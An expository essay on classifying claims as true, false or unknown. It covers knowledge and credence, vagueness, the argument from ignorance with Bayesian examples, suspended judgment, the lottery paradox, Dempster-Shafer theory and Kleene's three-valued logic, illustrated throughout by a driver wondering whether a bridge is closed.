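# Sorting claims into true, false and unknown, and acting without certainty

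## What it means to sort claims into true, false and unknown

Sorting claims into true, false and unknown is the habit of asking, when a claim matters, whether one knows it is true, knows it is false, or knows neither. The "unknown" category is the reason for the habit, because many decisions depend on claims that the person deciding cannot yet settle. Someone who uses only "true" and "false" will end up treating some guesses as facts.

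Suppose a driver hears from a neighbour, who heard it from somebody else, that the bridge on her way to work is closed. The claim is unknown to her, because she has some reason to take it seriously but not enough to know it. Then she finds a notice from the highway authority, dated that morning, that the bridge will stay shut until Friday. Now she knows the claim is true. If she had instead driven to the river and seen traffic crossing the bridge, she would have known it was false. If she later discovers that the notice was about a different bridge with a similar name, the claim is unknown to her again.

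The bridge was either open or closed the whole time the driver was wondering. A claim is true or false because of how the world is, but it is known or unknown only to a particular person at a particular moment. The engineer who put up the barriers may know that the bridge is closed while the driver does not.

A claim can therefore be true and stay unknown forever. *Certainty* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example that the number of people alive at this precise moment is even. This must be true or false, but nobody has any reason to favour either answer. Nobody could count every living person at a single instant, so in practice no one will ever settle it. The driver's claim is also unknown, but it is worth checking because she could settle it with a phone call.

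### Knowledge, belief, credence and certainty

To believe a claim is to take it to be true. Knowing it requires more, and the usual starting point is to define knowledge as justified true belief. Fischer, Erhardt and colleagues illustrate each part in *Justified True Belief revisited* with a case where it is missing. Someone who correctly guesses that a die landed on 3 does not know it, because a guess is not a good reason to believe it. A researcher with ample evidence that a drug works does not know that it works if she doesn't believe it. And someone who believed on good evidence that a treatment worked did not know it if the treatment was useless.

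The definition has well-known counterexamples. Suppose Peter leaves his watch on a table and goes to shower, and a burglar steals it and puts an identical one in its place. Peter believes there is a watch on the table, has good reason to, and is right, but only by luck, and many philosophers deny that he knows. The definition is still good enough for everyday sorting. Under its truth condition, a driver who is convinced that a bridge is open when it is closed does not know the claim to be true or to be false. The claim is unknown to her, and she has wrongly sorted it as true.

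Ordinary speakers use "know" more loosely than this. Fischer and colleagues gave 1,295 Americans short stories about a man named Steve and asked whether he "knows" a claim about astrophysics or climate change. They independently varied the quality of his evidence, whether the claim was true, and whether he was confident. Confidence had the largest effect, and making Steve uncertain cut the share who said he knows by about 42 percentage points. Making the claim true instead of false raised the share by about 18 points, and the quality of his evidence changed it by at most 5. When Steve was confident but the claim was false, more than half of the participants still said he knew it. Spatan and Semenescu (2024), in *Feeling of Certainty and the Shiftiness of Knowledge Utterances*, also found that people's readiness to say that someone knows a claim correlates closely with their own confidence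 in it. So when a neighbour says "I know the bridge is closed", a driver learns more about the neighbour's confidence than about the bridge.

Philosophers call a person's degree of confidence in a claim a credence, measured from 0 to 1. One way to find a person's credence is through betting. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty*, a bet pays $1 if Berlin is the capital of Germany. A person who considers $0.80 a fair price for that bet has a credence of 0.8 in the claim.

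"Certainty" can describe a person's state of mind or the strength of the evidence, and people confuse the two. Moon's *Certainty* distinguishes them using the example of Fred, who is certain that all vaccines are dangerous. That sentence describes Fred's mind, and it can be true even if he has no good evidence. "It is certain that the bomb went off at noon" describes the evidence. At full strength, certainty in the first sense is a credence of 1, and in the second it is evidence that leaves no possibility of error. A person can also have excellent evidence and still feel doubtful, so neither kind of certainty guarantees the other.

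The philosopher Peter Unger argued in 1975 that knowing something requires being certain of it, partly because "I know that it will rain, but I am not certain" sounds like a contradiction. He also compared certainty to flatness. A surface is flat only if it has no bumps at all, and almost every surface has bumps under a microscope. Likewise, a person is certain only if they have no doubt at all, which almost never happens. If both arguments are right, people know almost nothing, so nearly every claim would count as unknown and the sorting would be pointless.

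Most philosophers resist Unger's argument. Some reply that the standard for "certain" depends on the setting, as the standard for "straight" differs between repairing a television aerial and building a satellite. Others deny that knowing something requires being certain of it. Moon reports that Jason Stanley finds nothing wrong with saying that John knows which party a politician belongs to but, being cautious, is somewhat uncertain of it. Also, "I know for certain" means more than "I know", whereas the two would mean the same if knowing already required certainty. This last point seems the hardest for Unger to explain away.

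An experiment gives less direct support for this. In *Knowledge, Certainty and Assertion*, Turri told participants about Angelo, who is in a cabin in deer-hunting season when he hears two loud bangs. His daughter asks if somebody is hunting nearby. Among participants asked about certainty, 45% chose the option that Angelo is not certain but should tell her "yes" anyway. Among those asked about knowledge, only 18% separated what he knows from what he should say. Turri was testing when people may assert things, not whether Angelo could know without being certain, but many participants did not require him to be certain before answering. By the same ordinary standard, the driver who has read the right notice knows that the bridge is closed, even though the authority could have made a mistake.

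### Borderline claims

Suppose that barriers stop cars from using the bridge while cyclists and pedestrians cross freely. The driver can see all the relevant facts from the bank and still have no clear answer to whether the bridge is closed, because the ordinary use of "closed" does not settle this case. "The bridge is closed" is then a borderline claim, one that is neither clearly true nor clearly false because its words are vague.

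The standard example of a vague claim in psychology is that an olive is a fruit. A botanist will agree at once, but only by giving "fruit" a technical meaning that shoppers do not have in mind. Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished vagueness from ignorance in a 1902 dictionary entry, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* reproduces. He wrote that a vague statement is uncertain "because the speaker's habits of language were indeterminate", not because the person interpreting it is ignorant. Some logicians give vague statements a third truth value, which unknown claims do not need because they are already true or false.

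It can be hard to tell which sort of claim one is facing. *Knowledge and Vagueness* describes sorting stones three ways by eye, then putting the doubtful ones under a microscope and sorting again. Closer inspection settles many doubtful cases, and only those that would stay doubtful under every possible inspection are borderline in the full sense. People can also give up too soon on questions that sound as if they have no answer, such as where a snake's tail begins (it begins where the rib cage ends).

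A minority of philosophers reject the distinction. Epistemicism, which *Vagueness* covers alongside its rivals, is the view that vague words have sharp boundaries but people don't know where they are. "An olive is a fruit" would then be another unknown claim, but one that nobody could settle. The practical advice would hardly change. Inspecting the olive further would still be a waste of time, and anyone who needs an answer should agree on a definition.

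There is some evidence that people handle the two kinds of doubt differently. In *The Rumsfeld Effect*, Hampton, Aina and colleagues (2012) had 32 students judge 150 statements twice, a week apart. Half the students could answer only "true" or "false", while the others could also answer "not sure". For general knowledge, the extra option raised the consistency of answers from 82% to 90%, and students repeated about 80% of their "not sure" answers. For category statements such as the one about olives, consistency did not improve (82% and 81%), and students repeated only about half of their "not sure" answers. A larger experiment on categories, with 62 students, also found no improvement. So people seem to be fairly consistent about which facts they don't know, but not about which cases are borderline. However, an unstable "not sure" is a poor test for vagueness, because statements about the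 students' own lives showed the same pattern as the category statements, even though many of them have plain true-or-false answers.

### Known unknowns and unknown unknowns

Suspending judgment on a claim means considering it and neither believing nor disbelieving it, which is different from never having thought about it. If nobody had mentioned the bridge, the driver would have set off without wondering whether it was open, and the closure would have surprised her.

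Donald Rumsfeld, then the US Secretary of Defense, made the usual names for these two conditions famous, though he did not invent them. At a press conference on 12 February 2002, transcribed in CNN's *Pentagon Briefing* (2002), a reporter asked him whether there was evidence that Iraq had tried, or was willing, to supply terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, and mentioned reports that there was no evidence of a direct link. Rumsfeld answered that there are known knowns, things we know we know; known unknowns, things we know we do not know; and unknown unknowns, "the ones we don't know we don't know". He added that the last tend to be the difficult ones.

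Rumsfeld later gave examples in *Known and Unknown*. The exact extent of Iran's nuclear programme was a known unknown, a gap that the right questions might fill. The attacks of 11 September 2001 came out of an unknown unknown. He had picked up a version of the phrase in the late 1990s, on a commission assessing missile threats, where some intelligence briefers treated a lack of information about an activity as a sign that it was not happening. Keeping a separate class for unknown claims guards against this error of treating a claim as false because it has not been shown to be true, and equally against treating a claim as true because it has not been shown to be false. Missing evidence is still a reason to doubt a claim when a search would probably have found that evidence. If the highway authority lists every closure and this bridge is not on the list, the driver has good reason to think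 it is open.

The remark was a weak answer to the reporter, though, because once someone has put a question into words, the answer is at worst a known unknown. Another reporter at the briefing objected that the question had been whether Rumsfeld knew of any evidence, which was something he could know. Rumsfeld declined to judge the evidence publicly.

In *How can we know unknown unknowns?*, the psychologist Michael Smithson distinguishes two kinds of unknown unknowns. One is false conviction, in which a person thinks they know something and is wrong. For example, Rumsfeld stated as fact in the briefing that Iraq had an active weapons programme, but the inspectors who searched the country after the 2003 invasion found no stockpiles of such weapons. The other kind is plain unawareness. Scientific American's *Unknown Unknowns* describes islanders in Martinique who had no concept of refrigeration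 when a merchant brought them ice, so they could not have asked how to keep it.

Checking a belief against several sources, or trying to explain it to somebody else, can expose a false conviction. Someone who has never thought of a question has no belief to check, and usually needs a person with a different background to point out the gap. People cannot list their own current examples of either problem, because believing a claim means thinking it is true, and naming a question means having thought of it.

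### Which class, and what to do meanwhile

The practice is much older than the talk of known and unknown unknowns. The Chinese teacher Kong Qiu, known in English as Confucius, lived from 551 to 479 BCE by the traditional dates, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confucius*. In *The Analects*, the collection that preserves his teachings, he tells a pupil that knowledge is knowing when you know something and knowing when you don't (2.17). In James Legge's older translation, which Standard Ebooks publishes, the pupil is to "allow that you do not know it". The first version describes noticing one's own ignorance and the second describes admitting it, which a person can fail to do even after noticing.

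In the next passage (2.18), a student wants to know how to get an official post. Kong tells him to listen widely, set aside what seems doubtful, and assert the rest with care. Kong also tells him to observe widely, set aside what seems dangerous, and act on the rest with care.

*Knowledge Central* reports experiments by Turri, Friedman and Keefner in which participants were more likely to judge that someone should act when the story described that person as knowing a claim than when it described them as believing it or being certain of it. But a driver who does not know whether the bridge is closed still has to choose a road to work. On the usual view, her evidence determines how she should classify the claim. What she should do in the meantime also depends on how long the detour is, how bad it would be to reach the barriers and have to turn back, and whether she has time to telephone first.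 An ambulance driver with the same evidence would classify the claim the same way but might be right to take a different road.

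## Why keep a third class, and whether a probability could replace it

A separate class for unknown claims stops people from treating a lack of proof as a verdict, as some intelligence briefers Rumsfeld met did. It also keeps guesses out of later reasoning. Suppose the driver has heard only her neighbour's rumour but tells her office that the bridge is closed, and a colleague cancels a dentist's appointment to take over her nine o'clock meeting. Both are now relying on a rumour, but the colleague doesn't know it. If the driver had said she didn't know whether the bridge was closed, the colleague could have asked her to check first. Some philosophers treat this restraint as part of suspending judgment. Guilielmo's *Suspended Judgement Rebooted* describes a reading on which a person who suspends judgment on a claim is committed to using neither the claim nor its opposite as a premise.

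Finally, a list of unknown claims is also a list of things to find out. *Interpreting Null Findings from Trials of Alcohol Brief Interventions* gives an example from research on short counselling sessions for heavy drinkers. When a trial finds no significant difference between the counselled group and the control group, researchers can't tell from the usual statistics whether the counselling doesn't work or the trial was inconclusive. They may abandon a useful treatment if they read every such result as "it doesn't work", but leaving the question open may lead them to spend years looking for an effect that doesn't exist.

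### The argument from ignorance

Logic textbooks usually list the argument from ignorance as a fallacy. This is the argument that a claim is true because nobody has refuted it, or false because nobody has proved it. *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) compares a typical example, that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't, with the argument that a drug is safe because nobody has found side effects. The two arguments look alike, yet people accept the one about the drug all the time.

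The philosopher Douglas Walton explained the difference by asking what would have happened if the claim were true. If the drug were dangerous, proper tests would probably have revealed it, but nobody has a test that would reveal the absence of ghosts.

Some arithmetic shows how much an empty search is worth. Suppose the driver gives a credence of 0.5 to the claim that the bridge is closed. The highway authority's website lists 90% of closed bridges and never lists an open one. She looks, and the bridge isn't there. Now imagine 1,000 mornings like this one. The bridge is closed on 500 of them, and the website misses it on 50. It is open on the other 500, and the website never lists it. So she finds no listing on 550 mornings, and the bridge is closed on 50 of those, which is about 9%. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

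(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 0.05 / 0.55 ≈ 0.09

Her credence should fall from 0.5 to about 0.09. If the website listed only 10% of closures, it should fall only to 0.47, and the search would hardly have been worth making. Her starting credence also matters. If it had been 0.99 before she checked the good website, it should still be about 0.91 afterwards.

So the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is wrong as a general rule. Rumsfeld used it at NATO headquarters in June 2002, about United Nations inspectors' failure to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, replies that if finding something would raise the probability of a claim, then looking and not finding it must lower that probability. Before the driver looks, there is a 45% chance of a listing, which would raise her probability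 to 1, and a 55% chance of no listing, which would lower it to 0.09. Those two probabilities, weighted by their chances, average to the 0.5 she started with, so if one is above 0.5, the other must be below it.

But Stephens requires that the person not already be certain, have actually searched, and take into account everything else they know. A lack of bear tracks around a cabin is normally evidence that no bear has come by, but not for someone who never looked outside, or whose friend at the cabin likes to cover up bear tracks. *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* describes a shopper who smells no durian, a very pungent fruit, and concludes that the shop has none. To be safe, the shopper sniffs a mandarin to check that their nose is working. This is sensible, because finding nothing is not evidence of absence if the instrument used to search is broken.

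Statisticians can measure the difference between "we found nothing" and "we found that there is nothing". *Replication of null results* recommends the Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are under two rival hypotheses. Not finding the bridge on the good website is ten times as likely if the bridge is open as if it is closed, so the factor is 10 in favour of "open". For the poor website the factor is about 1.1, and a factor close to 1 means that the data favour neither hypothesis.

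Ordinary judgments seem to roughly follow this pattern. Hahn and colleagues gave 72 students arguments about four topics, such as whether a library had a book on its shelf, and asked them to rate how convincing each was from 0 to 10. Some arguments had the same form as the one about ghosts, such as "the catalogue does not say that the book is missing, so it is there." This form averaged 3.36 across all the topics but 6.16 for the library book. Concluding that the book is missing because the catalogue does not say it is there scored 4.0, presumably because people expect a catalogue to flag a missing book. The strength of an argument from ignorance then depends on the search behind it, and Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, accordingly describe the textbook examples as weak rather than unsound.

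The claim "the bridge is closed" is still unknown to the driver at a probability of 0.09, as it was at 0.5, because she doesn't yet know it to be false. She learned a good deal from her search, but the three classes alone can't record it.

### What suspending judgment involves

People who call a claim unknown have often suspended judgment on it, but a person can also believe a claim they call unknown. For example, someone may believe that Tenzing Norgay reached the summit of Everest while admitting that their evidence is too thin for knowledge.

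The philosopher Jane Friedman thinks that suspending judgment takes more than considering a claim and neither believing nor disbelieving it, which is the traditional definition. In a case from *Suspended Judgment* (Friedman 2013), a reader starts to wonder whether Friedman's mother served on the jury in a 1970 bank robbery trial. The plumber then calls him over to look at a leaking shower, and he forgets the question. Although he has considered the question and has no belief about it, he has stopped thinking about it without suspending judgment.

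Friedman concludes that suspending judgment is an attitude in its own right, and that its object is a question. English grammar gives this some support, since people suspend judgment about *whether* it will rain, never *that* it will rain. In *Why Suspend Judging?* (2017), Friedman goes further, arguing that a person suspends judgment on a question if and only if they are inquiring into it. Inquiring need not involve doing anything. It is enough to aim to answer the question and be alert to information that bears on it.

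Friedman argues separately that inquiring involves suspending judgment and that suspending judgment involves inquiring. For the first claim, she points out that "I know who won the election, but I'm curious about who won" sounds wrong. She allows that a person can be in this state, for instance when they have forgotten where they put their keys and wonder about it although the knowledge is still in their memory. But something has gone wrong, because they are treating a closed question as open. She explains that all inquiry includes suspended judgment, which clashes with knowing the answer. For the second claim, she asks what colour Thomas Jefferson's Ferrari was. Anyone who realises that Jefferson had no Ferrari should stop both inquiring and suspending judgment at the same moment. She offers this as support for the link, not as a proof.

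Masny (2018), in *Friedman on suspended judgment*, objects that this style of argument would also show that anyone who inquires must be curious, since curiosity and wondering clash with knowledge just as suspended judgment does. Masny's counterexample is a mildly depressed detective who investigates a bicycle theft conscientiously but doesn't care who did it.

Friedman and Masny both seem to give too little attention to questions that nobody can answer. Friedman holds that detectives who have exhausted every lead can still reasonably keep a case open. Masny replies that it makes no sense to aim at something one believes to be impossible. But his own account also requires an aim, since it says that a person suspends judgment on a claim when they neither believe nor disbelieve it, believe that this is their position, and intend to reach a judgment. Most people who consider the claim that the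 number of people alive at this moment is even will leave it undecided and have no intention of ever deciding it, so neither account easily fits them.

McGrath's *Being Neutral* separates several states that other philosophers run together, including suspending judgment and agnosticism. For McGrath, suspending judgment means putting it off. A patient with suspicious spots on their skin may have fairly good reason to think them harmless and still wait for the test results before making up their mind. Agnosticism is a middling degree of confidence, too low for belief and too high for disbelief. An American asked which of two English football teams has the better goalkeeper may be agnostic and not plan to return to the question. The reasons for the two states also differ. Better evidence arriving on Friday is a reason to put off judging until then, but not a reason to be 50% confident today.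 If an official is about to destroy the only document that bears on a question, putting off judgment is pointless, even if the document leaves the reader 50% confident.

Guilielmo defends something close to the traditional view. He says a person suspends judgment when they have finished considering a claim and find they can't judge it except arbitrarily. A pedestrian who can't tell whether an approaching car will stop is in this state, without having committed herself to anything. The man with the leaking shower is not, Guilielmo says, because he stopped considering the question before he had finished, like a cook interrupted by a neighbour.

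McGrath's distinctions are the most useful part of this debate for sorting claims. They suggest that marking a claim "unknown" should not by itself oblige anyone to investigate it. Whoever keeps the list can add a separate mark to the claims worth pursuing, and leave others, such as those about the goalkeepers and the headcount, without investigating them.

### Replacing the classes with credences

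A more radical proposal is to drop the three classes and give every claim a probability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality, argues for this in *I don't know*, an edited conversation with a friend. He says that "I don't know" is "always something to say, not to think". When the friend asks how many apples are on a tree that neither of them has seen, Yudkowsky answers "10 to 1000". If somebody staked a million dollars against his one dollar that the tree had fewer than 20 apples, he would take the bet. So he already has some view about how probable that is, whether he admits it or not.

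Yudkowsky's case is partly practical, since people have to act and "I don't know" is never an available action. Someone who says it about a medical procedure will still either have the procedure or not. He suspects that many people use the phrase as cover for doing whatever they already felt like doing. He accepts it in conversation as a short way of saying "I have nothing to add to what you already know", or to avoid misleading a listener who would mistake a guess for a fact.

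A reader's comment under the post shows that the right answer depends on what the listener needs. The commenter is 95% confident that a box weighs between 10 and 50 pounds. Asked for its weight, he would say "I don't know", because the range is too wide to be useful. If he learned that the courier's limit was 70 pounds, he would say confidently that the box was under it. If a mistake might get someone killed, he would point the listener to the scales.

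Numbers are also more precise than words. Scott Alexander, in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, imagines a space expert who says that a landing on Mars before 2050 is "unlikely". That could mean 5% or 25%, and a space agency might plan differently for each. He answers the complaint that such numbers are false precision by saying that people who use them are often well calibrated.

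Yudkowsky argues in *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities* that if probabilities replace the three classes, "known to be true" should not become 1 and "known to be false" should not become 0. He converts probabilities into odds by dividing the chance that a claim is true by the chance that it is false. A probability of 0.5 becomes odds of 1, and 0.9 becomes 9. The probabilities 0.9999 and 0.99999 look almost identical, but their odds are 9,999 and 99,999, so moving from the first to the second takes evidence about ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. A probability of 1 would mean infinite odds, which no finite amount of evidence can produce.

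This seems right as a warning about factual claims, but it is less convincing as mathematics. Ordinary probability theory gives "the bridge is closed or it is not" a probability of 1, and Yudkowsky concedes that mathematicians would have to derive some standard theorems again without that value. His argument also doesn't change what counts as known unless knowing something requires a credence of 1. If it does, almost every claim is unknown, which is the conclusion Unger's argument led to.

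### The lottery paradox

One compromise is to keep the three classes but define them by probability: a claim counts as true if its probability is at least 0.99, false if it is at most 0.01, and unknown if it lies in between. In 1961 the philosopher Henry Kyburg published a puzzle that poses a problem for any such rule.

Suppose a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. Each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing, which is above the cut-off, so the rule classes "this ticket will lose" as true for every ticket. Someone who accepts all of these claims and combines them must also accept that every ticket will lose, even though they know that one will win.

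The problem already appears with eleven tickets. The probability that the first ten tickets will all lose is 0.99, which just meets the threshold, but for the first eleven it is 0.989. So the rule classes each of the eleven claims as true, but the statement that they are all true as unknown.

Raising the cut-off still leaves the paradox in larger lotteries. With a cut-off of 0.9999, a lottery of 1,000 tickets causes no problem, but one of 100,000 tickets does. A cut-off of exactly 1 avoids the paradox but makes nearly every factual claim unknown.

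Kyburg's answer was to accept each claim but refuse to combine them freely. That is consistent, but it gives up much of the point of calling claims true, which is to put them together and reason from them. Another answer is that ticket holders don't know their ticket will lose, however long the odds, so the claim belongs in the unknown class. This matches how many people talk, and it means that the classes don't depend on probability alone. Suppose that one in every 200 of the highway authority's notices is mistaken. A driver who has read the notice then has a credence of 0.995 that the bridge is closed, and most people would say that she knows it. The ticket holder has a credence of 0.999 that his ticket will lose, yet most people would say that he doesn't know it. Philosophers disagree about why. One suggestion is that the notice is connected to the bridge, whereas the ticket holder has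 only the number of tickets to go on.

Someone who uses only credences avoids the lottery paradox. They can consistently give a probability of 0.999 to each ticket losing and 0 to all of them losing. But they have no settled claims to reason from, so they must keep track of the uncertainty in every claim they use.

### What a single number leaves out

Suppose one coin has landed heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses, and nobody has ever tossed a second coin, which may be bent. With no reason to favour either side, a person should give heads a probability of 0.5 on the next toss of either coin. That number doesn't show how much more evidence there is about the first coin. The economist John Maynard Keynes, in his 1921 book on probability, called this the weight of the evidence. New evidence can raise or lower a probability, but it normally adds to the weight.

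The difference shows when more evidence comes in. Suppose each coin now lands heads ten times in a row. If every possible bias was equally likely before any tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is the number of heads so far plus one, divided by the number of tosses plus two. That probability rises from 0.5 to 11/12, or about 0.92, for the new coin, but only from 0.5 to 511/1,012, or about 0.505, for the well-tested coin.

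Alexander doesn't think this counts against using probabilities. A figure of 50% is meant to describe the balance between outcomes, not how much anyone knows. Plain words have the same limitation. People answer "no" when asked whether vaccines cause autism or whether drinking monkey's blood does, although there are dozens of careful studies on vaccines and none on monkey's blood. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports an answer can ask.

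Yudkowsky concedes a little more. When a reader asked him to compare a one-in-six chance of rolling a six with a one-in-six guess about ancient life on Mars, he answered that a single number "does throw away information", and that the amount of earlier evidence affects how much new evidence should change a person's belief and whether it is worth looking for more. But he would still bet at the same odds on both. This seems correct, though incomplete. A person loses this information if they report only 0.5 for the coin, but not if they keep a credence for every possible bias, because those credences cluster around "fair" for the tested coin and spread out for the untested one.

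Another reader of the post suggested showing the difference through prices. He might buy a bet on an election at 23 cents and sell it at 29, but buy a bet on a less clear question at 8 cents and sell it at 44. The wider gap shows that he is less sure what the right odds are. Others replied that someone with a definite credence would have no reason to leave such a gap, apart from caution and the cost of trading.

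Dempster-Shafer theory is designed to allow for such a gap. The statistician Arthur Dempster laid its foundations in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer developed it in a 1976 book. Probability theory splits a total of 1 between "true" and "false", but this theory splits it into support for the claim, support against it, and a part that the evidence leaves uncommitted. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the driver's neighbour has reliable information about the bridge, and a 40% chance that he is repeating gossip that has nothing to do with the facts. His report gives "closed" a support of 0.6. The other 0.4 stays uncommitted rather than going to "open", because gossip is no evidence that the bridge is open. The plausibility of "closed", which is 1 minus the support against it, is therefore 1.

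Dempster also gave a rule for combining independent sources. If a second neighbour, just as reliable, also reports that the bridge is closed, the evidence stays uncommitted only if both are repeating gossip. The chance of that is 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16, so support for "closed" rises to 0.84. If the second neighbour says the bridge is open, they can't both be reliable. The rule discards that possibility, which had a chance of 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, and rescales the rest to sum to 1, giving 0.375 for "closed", 0.375 for "open" and 0.25 uncommitted.

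Discarding conflicts can lead to bad conclusions. In an example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor gives 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour, while another gives 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. A tumour is the only diagnosis that both allow, so the rule gives it full support, although each doctor thought it very unlikely. Defenders of the theory can answer that neither doctor should have ruled out the other's diagnosis, and that probability theory also gives odd results when people assign zeros carelessly. Even so, it is worth checking how much conflict the rule has discarded.

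The theory does distinguish the two coins. All of the support is uncommitted for the untested coin, while the support for the tested coin is divided almost evenly between heads and tails. But "uncommitted" and "unknown" mean different things, since the result of the next toss is unknown even for the thoroughly studied coin. The theory is also less helpful for making choices. Someone who has to bet on the untested coin has a support of 0 and a plausibility of 1 for heads, and needs a further rule to turn these into a price. A common rule is to split the uncommitted support evenly, which gives 0.5 again.

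### Using a class and a number together

A probability is more useful than the label "unknown" when somebody has to choose. The driver's claim was unknown at 0.5 and still unknown at 0.09, but that difference could easily change which road she should take, because how probable a closure must be to justify the detour depends on how bad each mistake would be. People can also use a bare "unknown" as an excuse for not thinking, as Yudkowsky says.

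The three classes give other people a more useful record than probabilities do. A colleague who hears "0.6" can't tell whether it comes from a careful survey or a guess, and may not realise that a phone call would settle the matter. The classes are also easier to apply, because most people can say whether they know a rumour to be true, but few can say whether they give it a probability of 0.55 or 0.65.

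The label "unknown" and a probability serve different purposes, so there is little reason to choose between them. The driver might write: "Bridge closed? Unknown, about 0.6, one neighbour's word, authority's phone line opens at eight." This takes a few seconds longer than writing "true", but a colleague could use it to decide whether to wait until the line opens.

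## Drawing conclusions from claims whose truth is unknown

The driver's note that the bridge is "unknown, about 0.6" covers a single claim, but her journey depends on several. The quick road crosses the bridge and then goes through a tunnel, so both must be open. If she only wants to cross the river, either the bridge or the ferry will do. She may know whether some of these are open and not others, so she needs a way to classify compound claims, which join simpler claims with "not", "and" or "or".

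### Kleene's tables

In a 1952 book, the American logician Stephen Kleene set out the best-known rules for reasoning with claims whose truth is unknown. The rules determine whether a compound claim is true, false or unknown based on the status of its parts.

"Not" turns true into false and false into true, and leaves unknown unchanged. If the driver doesn't know whether the bridge is open, she also doesn't know whether it is not open.

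An "and" claim is false if either part is false, true if both parts are true, and otherwise unknown. Suppose a driver knows that the tunnel is shut but not whether the bridge is open. Then "the bridge and the tunnel are both open" is false, and she doesn't need to phone to ask about the bridge. If she knows instead that the tunnel is open, the claim is unknown until she phones.

An "or" claim is true if either part is true, false if both are false, and otherwise unknown. If she knows the ferry is running, "the bridge is open or the ferry is running" is true, and again she doesn't need to ring.

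| A | B | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | unknown | unknown | true |
| true | false | false | true |
| unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| unknown | false | false | unknown |
| false | false | false | false |

If true is 1, unknown is ½ and false is 0, then "not A" is 1 minus the value of A, "A and B" is the smaller of the two values, and "A or B" is the larger. The order of A and B makes no difference. The ½ is not a probability. If two unrelated claims each have a probability of 0.5, the probability that both are true is 0.25, but the rule for "A and B" gives ½.

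### Where the tables go wrong

The claim "the bridge is open to cars or it is not open to cars" has to be true, but the tables make it unknown because the driver doesn't know whether either part is true. They also make "the bridge is open to cars and it is not open to cars" unknown, although it has to be false. The tables make any compound claim unknown when all its parts are unknown, so even a truth of logic never comes out true in that case.

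*Borderline vs. Unknown*, by Ciucci, Dubois and Lawry, compares two men to show how an unknown claim differs from a borderline one. Nobody has recorded whether George is single, but he either is or isn't, so "George is single or not single" is true. Paul's height makes him a borderline case of "tall", and no undiscovered fact about him would settle whether he is tall. Some logicians therefore accept that "Paul is tall or not tall" is borderline too, though others dispute this.

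The mistake matters in practice because databases use these tables to handle missing entries. In SQL, the standard language for querying databases, a request for every patient who is under 65 or not under 65 leaves out patients whose age is missing. A clinic that used this request to write to all its patients would not contact the ones with missing ages.

The tables can also fail when two different claims are connected. Suppose a repair crew always has exactly one of two bridges closed, and the driver hasn't heard which one is closed this week. "The north bridge is open" and "the south bridge is open" are both unknown to her. The tables then make "at least one bridge is open" unknown, although she knows it is true. If she only writes down a status for each bridge separately, she loses the information that exactly one of them is closed.

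### "Unknown" as a state of information

Dubois, in *Uncertainty Theories, Degrees of Truth and Epistemic States*, blames these failures on treating "unknown" as a third truth value. A tossed coin hidden under a cup shows heads or tails, and "don't know" is not a third face. Dubois represents what a person knows about a claim as the set of truth values it could still have: {true} if they know it is true, {false} if they know it is false, and {true, false} if they know neither. He thinks that using Kleene's logic to describe ignorance confuses this last set with a third truth value.

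This objection applies to every possible table, not only Kleene's. The driver doesn't know whether the bridge is open, and she may not know whether the ferry is running either. In that case, "the bridge is open or the bridge is not open" is true, but "the bridge is open or the ferry is running" is unknown. Both claims join two unknown claims with "or", and a table has only one entry for "unknown or unknown", so that entry will be wrong for one of them.

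With credences, too, you need to know how two claims are related to work out the probability that at least one is true. If each has a probability of 0.5, that probability could be anything from 0.5 to 1. It is 1 if one claim is the denial of the other, 0.75 if the claims are independent, and 0.5 if they are always both true or both false.

In *Multi-valued logics*, Ginsberg ranks the statuses of claims on two scales. On one, "true" is higher than "false". The other measures how much information a person has, and there "unknown" is below both "true" and "false", which are not ranked against each other. Writing "unknown" as ½ makes it look like a point halfway between false and true, when it means that the person has less information.

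Kleene's tables suit some other purposes. A computer program that has to work out whether a claim is true may run forever. A second program that needs the first one's result to evaluate "the claim is true or it is not" may then never finish either, and "no result" fairly describes both. But a driver who wonders about a bridge can see that the "or" claim is true without waiting for a result.

### Checking every case

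The remedy is to consider every way the unknown claims could turn out, which is called reasoning by cases. Dubois takes one version of it from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. The procedure is:

1. List the unknown claims and every combination of "true" and "false" they could have.
2. Cross out any combination that conflicts with something already known.
3. Work out the compound claim in each remaining case, using only "true" and "false".
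4. If it is true in every case, it is true. If it is false in every case, it is false. If the cases differ, it is unknown.

Two bridges can be open or closed in four combinations. The driver knows that exactly one bridge is closed, so she crosses out "both open" and "both closed". In the two remaining cases, "at least one bridge is open" is true and "both bridges are open" is false. "The north bridge is open" is true in one case and false in the other, so it stays unknown. Kleene's tables would have made all three claims unknown.

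If knowing a claim means that it is true in every case the person has not ruled out, then a person knows "A and B" exactly when they know A and know B. But they can know "A or B" without knowing either one. A probability cut-off such as 0.99 breaks the rule for "and", which is how the lottery paradox arises.

The drawback of the method is the number of cases. Ten unknown claims can have 1,024 combinations, and 20 can have more than a million. Kleene's tables are a safe first step because they give "true" or "false" only when the unknown parts could not change the result. An answer of "unknown" needs the full check only if the same unknown claim appears more than once or some of the claims are connected, because otherwise the full check would always give the same answer.

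### Jack, Anne and George

A puzzle by the computer scientist Hector Levesque shows how easily people miss this. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is unmarried. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The options are "yes", "no" and "cannot be determined".

Only Anne's marital status is unknown, so there are two cases. If she is married, she is looking at George, who is unmarried. If she is unmarried, Jack, who is married, is looking at her. The answer is yes in both cases.

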